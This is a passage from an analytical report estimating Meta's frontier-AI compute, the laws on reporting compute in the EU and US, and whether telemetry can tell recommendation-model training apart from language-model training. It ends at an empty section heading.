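Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but Meta's lab probably had little more than half as much as OpenAI. xAI used the least compute of the five labs, although its company owned far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. Ownership is a good guide to use for xAI because it had no large ranking business competing for the same chips.

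Epoch AI estimated the compute available to Meta's lab by multiplying Meta's 1.72 million working H100-equivalents by the lab's share, which it put at about 52%, and adding about 91,000 that Meta rented from cloud companies. There is little direct evidence for the 52%. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of Meta's new compute that year to the lab. Epoch AI set the range at 33–80% and called the result "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

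Google has disclosed a split of its compute, but the split doesn't settle how much goes to frontier training. Its chief financial officer said about half of Google's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business. That business also runs Gemini for corporate customers, so Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half belonged to DeepMind, and estimated the lab's overall share at 32–67%. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the half-and-half split, because running Gemini for consumers would add to DeepMind's total and leave little for Google's other AI products.

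Even an accurate estimate of a lab's total compute would overstate how much it uses for frontier training, because the lab's chips also serve users and run experiments. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, about 13% of the 248,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Meta had for frontier work at the end of 2024.

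### Compute that Meta could switch

A list of known training runs has the opposite weakness. It includes only runs that a company has described, so it omits a platform's recommendation chips even if the company could use them to train a language model next month. In a quarter when Meta releases no model, a reader of the list might conclude that Meta has no frontier capacity.

When Meta reported its results in October 2026, it said its capacity gives it the flexibility to divide resources among model training, core business growth and new products. It didn't say how much compute it could move between these uses or how quickly.

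A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Subtracting the lab's 890,000 H100-equivalents from the 1.72 million in operation leaves about 830,000 for recommendation and other uses. Meta couldn't easily take chips away from serving feeds and ads, so suppose 30–60% of the 830,000 were training models or running experiments. Some of those would be too scattered for a large job, so suppose 25–75% of them sat in large, well-connected clusters. The switchable part would then be

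- at the low end, 830,000 × 0.30 × 0.25 ≈ 62,000 H100-equivalents;
- at the high end, 830,000 × 0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 374,000.

Both pairs of percentages are guesses, since Meta has published neither. Even the low end is nearly twice the size of the Behemoth run. The lab could also pause its own experiments to free chips for one large run, which would probably be easier than taking chips from ranking. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did, with half for research, pausing experiments would add up to about 500,000 chips.

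Switching a cluster from recommendation systems to frontier training would be nearly invisible from outside. Meta wouldn't need to buy chips or construct buildings, and the site's cooling equipment would look the same from above.

### The estimate for the end of 2026

Epoch AI hasn't published a formal estimate of Meta's fleet for the end of 2026, but three rough methods give similar figures. Meta added about 1.48 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

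1. Meta's capital spending for 2026, at the midpoint of its forecast, is about 1.9 times the 2025 figure. If each dollar also buys about 30% more computing power, the long-run trend that Epoch AI cites, Meta will add about 3.7 million.
2. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Meta's purchases grew at that rate, it would also add about 3.7 million.
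3. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $140 billion would pay for about 3.7 gigawatts of complete AI data centres. With the same chips as Prometheus, they would hold about 4.2 million. This is probably too high, because Meta also buys ordinary servers, as well as land and buildings for later years.

The methods aren't fully independent, since they all assume that Meta keeps spending in much the same way. If chips didn't get cheaper at all, the first method would give only 2.9 million. With an estimate of 3.7 million, Meta would own about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If 74% of them were running, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 4.4 million would be in operation. Prometheus, Aiken and Gallatin together account for about 1 million of those, so satellite data on the three sites would cover less than a quarter of the operating fleet.

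If the lab's share is still between 33% and 81%, it has 1.5 to 3.6 million of those H100-equivalents, or 2.3 million at 52%. Rented compute adds to this. The press-reported cloud contracts that Meta signed in 2025 are worth roughly $7–8 billion a year. At about $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, they would add about 640,000 H100-equivalents if all were running in full, but some were still starting up early in 2026. Zuckerberg's emphasis on the lab makes a share in the upper half of the range more likely, but no figure confirms it.

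The next table repeats the Llama 3 calculation for several fleets, using 40% utilization and 90 days for each. The last column shows a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times the compute used to train Llama 3.

| Meta's compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Share needed for Llama 3 | Share needed for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s planned for the end of 2024 | 350,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.5% | 93% |
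| Estimated in operation, end of 2024 | 562,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2% | 58% |
| Estimated in operation, end of 2025 | 1.72 million | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.7% | 19% |
| Estimated in operation, end of 2026 | 4.4 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.3% | 7% |
| Prometheus alone, end of November 2026 | 770,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.6% | 42% |

At this rate, Prometheus could repeat the whole Llama 3 run in about a day and a half if one job could use every chip, which is probably not the case. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of one another as one site, whether or not a network connects them.

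A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 7% of the estimated fleet for a quarter. With utilization at 20% and half the fleet reserved for ranking and inference, it would need about 30%. Meta doesn't appear to have published the training compute of Muse Wonder, its current frontier model, so the last column doesn't show how much of the fleet that model needed.

Meta's next large site will make these shares even smaller. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site will have more than 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Meta's entire fleet is estimated to have in operation now. None were running when Epoch AI compiled the page.

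### The disclosure that would help most

Epoch AI's figures make it possible to work out which missing number causes most of the uncertainty about Meta's lab. The estimate, leaving aside rented compute, is a product of two factors:

lab's compute = chips in operation × lab's share.

For the end of 2025, the top of the 90% range for chips in operation is 1.7 times the bottom (2.29 million against 1.31 million). For the lab's share, the top is about 2.5 times the bottom (81% against 33%). When independent errors multiply, the squares of the logarithms of these ratios add up:

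(ln 1.75)² + (ln 2.45)² ≈ 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.11.

The square root of 1.11 is about 1.05, and e^1.05 is about 2.9, which matches the ratio in Epoch AI's result (1.52 million to 531,000). The lab's share therefore accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty. The table shows how much one disclosure from Meta would narrow the range.

| What Meta discloses | Top of the range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2.9 |
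| Chips owned | 2.7 |
| Chips in operation | 2.5 |
| The lab's share of chips in operation | 1.7 |

If Meta published the share of its compute that its AI lab uses, outsiders could estimate the lab's compute about as precisely as they can estimate OpenAI's, with the top of the range about 1.7 times the bottom in both cases. OpenAI's estimate is that precise because the company disclosed how much power its data centres use. The same disclosure from Meta would help much less, because Meta's data centres also run Instagram and Facebook.

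The most useful number for estimating frontier training would be the share of Meta's AI chip-hours in a year that went into developing general-purpose models, including experiments. The share should be based on the type of work, not the business unit doing it, or it would have the same problem as Google's cloud figure. Meta would also have to state the unit. Google didn't say whether its "half" referred to power, money or computing speed, and the share can differ between these measures when one part of a company uses newer chips than another.

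An annual share would describe how Meta used its chips over the past year, so outsiders could still learn little from it about how much compute Meta could move to frontier training at short notice. To estimate that amount, they would also need to know how many of Meta's recommendation chips are in clusters large enough for a frontier training job.

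## What AI laws require platforms to report about compute

The main AI laws in force in December 2026 require information about certain models. They don't require Meta to disclose how many AI chips it has, how it divides them, or when it moves a cluster from recommendation to frontier training. The laws cover only models that can do many different things, so a recommendation model very probably falls outside them however much compute it uses.

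Lawmakers can base reporting duties on a model's training compute, a cluster's size, a developer's size or the sale of compute to customers. Most AI rules now in force that mention compute use a model's total training compute, and some also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The United States briefly had a reporting rule for large clusters that would have covered those used for recommendation, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

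### Europe's threshold for models

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

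Companies can't easily measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a practical test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for general-purpose models that don't meet these criteria and for models that meet them but aren't general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

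A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or learning that a model will cross it. Since developers reserve compute long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification gives the total to two significant digits and explains how the provider estimated it, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. Providers must also document the computing resources and energy they used, and the EU's AI Office can ask for those records, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

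The Commission should learn about a very large language model early, but the provider doesn't have to report that the GPUs training it were ranking ads a month before, or how many other GPUs it could move to training.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Meta, that would be nearly $8 billion if its latest quarterly revenue held for a full year. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, which gives Meta extra time for Llama 3 and Llama 4. PPC Land (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the duty to notify still applies.

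The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. The amendment gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms, with powers to demand information and carry out inspections, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Facebook and Instagram are very large online platforms under EU law, so the AI Office may be able to ask about their recommendation systems, but Meta has no standing duty to report the compute those systems use.

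### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To be covered, a model must also be trained on a broad data set, be designed for "generality of output" and be able to adapt to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

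Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. Meta earns that much in less than a day, but its size doesn't matter under the law until it has trained or started to train a covered model. Even then, it must report its safety practices and the model's uses, but not its clusters or FLOP totals.

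New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Lawmakers replaced that definition with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that power to ask for compute figures. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

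The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above the European threshold and well below the American one. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that models behind the frontier may pose serious risks in the future and may need further legislation.

### The cluster rule that Trump revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set separate reporting duties for models and clusters. Companies had to report any cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. The report had to include the cluster's location and total computing power.

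*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the reporting requirement in US Executive Order 14110 as a duty on cloud providers, but the order covered any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster. A platform would have had to report a cluster of that size even if it only ranked ads.

Few clusters were covered by the order's reporting requirement. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations" but did not specify a number format, so the table gives peak performance in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats for the clusters described earlier.

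| Cluster | Peak, 16-bit | Peak, 8-bit | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPUs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| One of Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes, if its five buildings count as one data centre |
| Prometheus, as Epoch AI estimated it for November 2026 | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Yes, if its buildings count as one data centre |

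Meta could have argued that each of the five buildings was a separate data centre, and each one alone would have been under the limit. A rule whose wording depends on buildings works poorly when developers train one model across several of them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported plans for the next six months to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to acquire a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second. The rule would also have raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. Because it referred to any AI training run, it could have covered a very large recommendation model too. Commerce hadn't finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

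The order also told Commerce to make US cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but didn't finalise it before the revocation either. The rule would have given the government no information about platforms that used their own chips.

### Bills in Congress

The leading federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition of a frontier model as California, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over that period would also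 have to hire a licensed independent verifier.

The bill counts spending on any kind of AI development, and the federal definition of AI it borrows expressly includes systems that make recommendations. Meta's spending on training its ads models would therefore count towards the $10 billion. Spending on recommendation models could move a company into a higher tier, but only after it had begun training a frontier model.

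LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of Congress's AI policy was still unclear. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own new frontier-risk rules on developers.

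Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft's underlying framework would apply to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Three senators have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Mollenkamp reported that an executive order Trump signed around the start of June 2026 sets up only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

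The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in 2025, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including recommendation models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentions no requirement that a system be general-purpose. Developers would have to submit covered systems for federal testing before release and hand over code, weights and training data on request. For an ads model, the training data would be records of what people clicked and bought. If the model changes every day, it is unclear when it would count as released.

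| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a platform report a recommendation cluster? | A recommendation model? | A switch to language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | No | Only if it is general-purpose | Only the new model, above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Very probably not | Only the new model, above 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | Very probably not | Only the new model, above 10²⁶ |
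| Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force | Yes, above 10²⁰ operations a second | Arguably, above 10²⁶ | Only a new model above 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | No | Very probably not | Only the new model, above 10²⁶ |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ | Only the new model, above 10²⁶ |

Some rules already in force apply to recommendation systems, for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. A 2024 EU energy rule requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their yearly energy use, but not their chips or what the chips are used for. Since March 2022, China has required platforms to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, and both ByteDance and Tencent have done so. These registrations describe an algorithm's type and purpose, but not its compute.

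### How soon a recommendation model reaches the thresholds

Suppose a platform trains a recommendation model on 4,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at an MFU of 20%. That is close to the estimated scale of GEM, Meta's main ads model. The cluster performs

4,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.20 = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The table compares this with the same cluster after a switch to a language model at 40% MFU.

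| Threshold | Recommendation model, 20% MFU | Language model, 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's sign of a general-purpose model | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities | 58 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the line in the American laws and bills | 580 days | 290 days |

GEM's training compute grew fourfold in the latest year that Meta described. Another fourfold increase would cut the 580 days to about 145. Recommendation models won't stay below the compute thresholds for long, so their legal position depends on whether they meet the definition of a general-purpose model.

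### Why the definition may still exclude them

The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's examples of narrow models that fall outside the rules, even when trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, include ones that play chess or predict the weather. The Commission also excludes a speech-transcription model, even though the model produces text and passes the practical test, because transcribing is all it does well.

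GEM looks a lot like the chess example, since it doesn't generate language and can't take on a new kind of task. The American definition also seems to exclude GEM, because Meta didn't design it for general output. Engineers call some recommendation models "foundation models" because many products share them, but that doesn't meet the legal test.

A regulator could still argue for including GEM. Hundreds of smaller models learn from it, which fits the part of the EU definition about integration into "a variety of downstream systems". It also predicts several things, such as clicks and purchases, for several apps. The dispute would be over whether those are distinct tasks or one task with different labels. The second reading seems much more natural, though no court has ruled on it.

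Language models used as recommenders are harder to exclude. Suppose Meta took a Muse model that had already crossed 10²⁵ FLOP and kept training it on people's behaviour. The Commission treats anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of the same model, so the recommender would have Muse's legal status and the extra training would count towards Muse's total compute. Meta couldn't avoid this by keeping the model in-house, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product.

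A platform that started from another company's model could use more compute before it counted as a provider. Under the Commission's test, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 73 days on the example cluster.

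A new model trained on user behaviour alone would more easily count as narrow. The law could therefore treat two recommenders differently because of how their training began, even if they rank the same feed with the same accuracy.

### Counting a model that never stops training

The EU counts compute cumulatively over a model's life, so the total for a recommendation model in continuous training goes up every day.

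A 30-day main run on the example cluster would use 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the platform then updated the model continuously with 500 of the GPUs, it would add about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, and the model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after another 223 days, with no change in the training that day. If the platform instead retrained the model from scratch every six months, each version would stop at about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below that level.

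Starting each version from the old one's weights would change the result again, because the Commission adds the compute used to train any weights a developer reuses. Much of that early compute went into training on ads that no longer run, so after a few years the cumulative total would be a poor measure of what the model can do.

The Commission's count also leaves out the compute that trained a parent model when a smaller model learns by imitating it, so the many models that learn from GEM would have low counts. It excludes exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it, too, which would cover much of the compute that platforms use to test changes to their ranking models.

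These complications have no legal effect while the law treats GEM as narrow. They would matter under a rule based on compute alone, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or if Meta moved its recommendations to a general-purpose language model.

### When the platform supplies its own compute

All the thresholds above rely on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way of checking them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil-society groups asked the EU, in an open letter in November 2026, to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute.

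*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud companies as observers, much as banks check their customers' identities and keep records to help prevent money laundering. A cloud company already records who rents its chips, how many and for how long, for billing. It could keep those records for regulators, check developers' claims against them, and cut off customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could do much of this without reading customers' code or data.

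The scheme works best for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cloud providers could observe nearly all of their computing. Meta's frontier lab rented only about 91,000 of its estimated 996,000 H100-equivalents, so outside providers would have seen about 9% of its compute. If Meta had moved a ranking cluster to the lab, they probably would not have seen the switch.

Heim and colleagues counted Meta as a compute provider even though it mainly served itself, and argued that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. Their approach would give Meta's infrastructure division a legal duty to report, but the division's reports wouldn't be an independent check on Meta's AI lab. An outside cloud company faces its own penalties for hiding a customer's activity, and its invoices have to match the customer's payments. Meta's infrastructure team and AI lab are part of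 one company and would share any penalty.

Even outside providers may be only partly independent of the AI developers they supply, since Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. But when the provider and developer are separate companies, an investigator can still compare their records. If Meta leased data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as the two reportedly discussed, Meta could check Anthropic's claims, but nobody outside Meta would be checking Meta's.

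The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could fill some of the gap. They would have access at any time to a very large developer's records, which might include logs of what its GPUs ran. But they would be judging how well the developer manages catastrophic risks, so they might not audit its compute.

### Reporting clusters and companies instead

A cluster exists before anyone trains a model on it, so a rule requiring platforms to report clusters doesn't depend on arguments about how general a model is. It would also give earlier warning. At 40% utilization, Prometheus could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days if one job could use the whole site. The low estimate of what Meta could switch from recommendation, 62,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 47 days. Inspectors could check a reported cluster against its power supply, whereas a finished training run leaves few physical traces of its FLOP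 total.

A law could instead require each company to report the share of its chip-hours that goes into general-purpose models each year. This is the most important figure missing from outside estimates of Meta's lab. Company-level reporting would also cover chips that Meta owns, rents and moves around, which a list of clusters might not.

Reporting the hours would take modest effort for a company like Meta, whose scheduler already assigns its training jobs to chips. Classifying them would take more judgement, because training a language model to recommend ads could count as frontier work, advertising or both. A company would have a reason to choose the label that attracted less attention.

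A stronger objection is that a list of a company's clusters, with their locations and sizes, would be useful to competitors, spies and saboteurs. A regulator could keep these lists confidential, but then the public would learn little from them, and one successful hack would expose every company's clusters.

Cluster rules also cover harmless work, including ad ranking, weather forecasting and drug research. The old threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s was high enough to limit this. Reaching it would take about 40,000 GPUs of the kind in the example, and a complete data centre for them would cost roughly $3.4 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Few organisations build on that scale. But chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies unless lawmakers raised it. A company could also stay below it by dividing a cluster on paper.

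Limiting the reporting duty to companies that already develop frontier models would avoid most of the harmless cases, and those companies already have staff who deal with AI regulators. But it would miss a platform with a huge recommendation fleet that had not yet trained a frontier model, which was roughly Meta's position in 2022.

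## Can recommendation training be told apart from language-model training?

If a law made Meta report how many chip-hours it spends on general-purpose models, regulators could try to check the figure with workload classification, which infers from measurements what kind of job the chips are running. Classification would probably have been easy for the ranking models of 2021, but it looks much harder for models such as GEM, which resemble language models more closely.

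No published study appears to have tested whether recommendation training can be told apart from language-model training, either at platform scale or on a few GPUs. Researchers have mostly tried to tell training from inference, which doesn't answer this question because ranking models and language models both need training.

### What the signals could show

The company that runs a cluster can measure almost everything about it. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and found that providers often already record power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Meta runs its own clusters, so it could also inspect the code and data. Outsiders depend on Meta for nearly all of this information. The main exceptions are a site's electricity use, which a utility can meter, and a server's power draw, which an inspector can measure by attaching sensors to its power cables.

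| Signal | Who can collect it | Classic ranking model | Language model | Why it may mislead now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job size | Operator, from its scheduler | Mostly 8 to 256 GPUs | Thousands of GPUs or more, for weeks | GEM uses several thousand GPUs |
| Arithmetic speed | Operator, from counters on the chip | Roughly 2–12% of peak | About 40% of peak | GEM reaches 20–25%, and some language models do no better |
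| Traffic between chips | Operator, or an inspector with a network tap | All-to-all exchanges in every step | Mostly gradients and slices of weights | Some language models also use all-to-all exchanges |
| Training data read | Operator, from storage records | Tens of petabytes | Tens of terabytes of text | Video and images take up far more space than text |
| Memory use | Operator, from counters on the chip | Mostly embedding tables | Mostly weights, gradients and intermediate results | Both can fill the memory |
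| Power draw | Operator, utility or inspector | Probably lower, because GPUs wait for data | High, with a dip in each step | Both repeat a regular cycle |

Job size would once have been enough to tell the two apart in most cases. Meta (2024) wrote that a typical generative AI job may need tens of thousands of GPUs for several weeks, far more than most ranking jobs used. Today a size limit could flag the ads model GEM and miss a language model like DeepSeek's V3, which trained on only 2,048 GPUs. Job length may help more, since ads models keep training on new data.

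The most distinctive traffic in classic ranking models comes from embedding tables. *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022) gives recommendation models as its example of a workload with all-to-all exchanges, and describes all-reduce as the most common pattern in distributed training generally. But *RDMACell* (2026) lists all-to-all traffic among the causes of congestion in language-model training. Mixture-of-experts models produce this traffic when GPUs send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. An inspector with detailed traffic records could look for the small exchange of identifiers that precedes each exchange of embedding vectors in a ranking job.

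The amount of data a job reads relative to the compute it uses may be a better clue. Llama 3 used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on roughly 65 terabytes of text, or about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per byte. A ranking model that trained on 4,000 GPUs for 30 days, at the speed assumed in the previous section, would use about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it read 30 petabytes, in line with the runs that Mudigere and colleagues described in 2021, it would use about 1.7 × 10⁸ FLOP per byte, less than 1/3,000 of Llama 3's figure. The gap would remain wide even if these estimates were far off, though training on video would narrow it. Inspectors would need Meta's storage records to measure how much data a job read.

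### What researchers have tested

Two 2022 papers are among the work closest to this question. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 deep-learning jobs, including each GPU's power draw, temperature and memory use, and invited others to identify the neural network each job was training. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) summarised each job from beginning to end and identified the network at least 95% of the time. Methods that used only a short sample reached 90%.

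This suggests that different networks leave different traces, but the test was fairly easy. The ten types of network worked with images, text or graphs, and none made recommendations. Every type in the test data also appeared in the classifier's training data. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the data by GPU, not by job, so readings from one job could end up in both the training and test sets and raise the score. Ansari describes the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but all the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the classifier never had to separate training from anything else.

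*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether training can be distinguished from other workloads. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, including power, clock speed and memory use, sampled once a second. The text describes 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining, although one table lists only 16 non-AI workloads. The study included 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU.

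The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 30-second samples of data, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. For undisguised jobs, it was almost as accurate on types of GPU it had not seen before.

Rahman and Tajdari do not name any recommendation models in their paper. The training jobs they describe include image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and none used more than eight GPUs. They list predictive analytics, which arguably includes ad ranking, among the kinds of work they did not cover.

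Even a perfect score on their test wouldn't let an inspector distinguish ranking-model training from language-model training. Training is easier to recognise than inference partly because it includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Ranking models also need a backward pass when they train, so the classifier would probably label a ranking job as training too, which would be correct.

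Rahman and Tajdari also found that simple averages can mislead. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an H100, 101 had an arithmetic intensity in the same range as training. They concluded that a classifier needs to track how the readings change over time.

Inspectors who don't trust a chip's own readings could use an external sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested one clamped around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU than the H100. The 930 five-second traces it recorded covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

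Training stood out most clearly when the GPU updated the model's parameters, because the chip then spent much of its time waiting for memory and drew less power. This step might also help identify ranking models, since a language-model update typically changes every weight, while a ranking update changes only the dense layers and the embedding rows that the latest examples used. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the public data would help little. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power records, also covers only language models.

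Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their method requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, but inspectors wouldn't need a sensor on every GPU. Suppose a language-model run used 16,384 of the roughly 305,000 GPUs that Epoch AI estimates for Prometheus, or 5.4%. If inspectors chose 55 GPUs at random, the chance of including at least one from the run would be 1 − 0.946⁵⁵, or about 95%.

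Metering a whole site's power would be much less intrusive. Large training jobs typically alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging data, which draws less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this cycle and presents a detector that follows it even when its speed drifts. With at least two readings a second, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It has not been tested on measurements from a real site, because the researchers had none.

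The detector responds to any similar cycle, and ranking jobs may have one. In the ads model that Zhang and colleagues studied, computing and exchanging embeddings took about 0.8 seconds per step on 1,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues' job on 98,000 GPUs took 33 minutes for 100 steps, or about 20 seconds per step. This is well outside the range the detector searched, although it might still detect shorter cycles within each step. Without changes, the detector could flag the ads model and miss the much larger language model.

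Inspectors could also record what approved work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, with inference and idle time as the approved work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

On a platform, the approved work would have to include ranking training, which shares many of its phases with the training that inspectors want to detect. Ranking teams also change their models constantly. When Kimpson fitted the monitor to text generation alone, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. A new ranking model could also set off the alarm until inspectors had recorded it.

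A calibration mistake can also stop a monitor from raising alarms. When Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold but left it out of the data that defined normal work, the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors can catch such a mistake by running a known training job and checking that it triggers an alarm.

A platform would also have to let inspectors record its ranking jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. So the recordings could expose an ads model's design to anyone who obtained them.

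Meta, Google and ByteDance could run the missing experiment because they train both kinds of model at scale. They would need to record ranking and language-model jobs on the same hardware, include recent designs such as GEM, and test the classifier on types of model absent from its training data. Heim and colleagues note that Google and Alibaba have released data about jobs on their clusters, which outside researchers could use as a starting point. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem, and telling recommendation training apart from language-model training remains unsolved.

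### Two kinds of error

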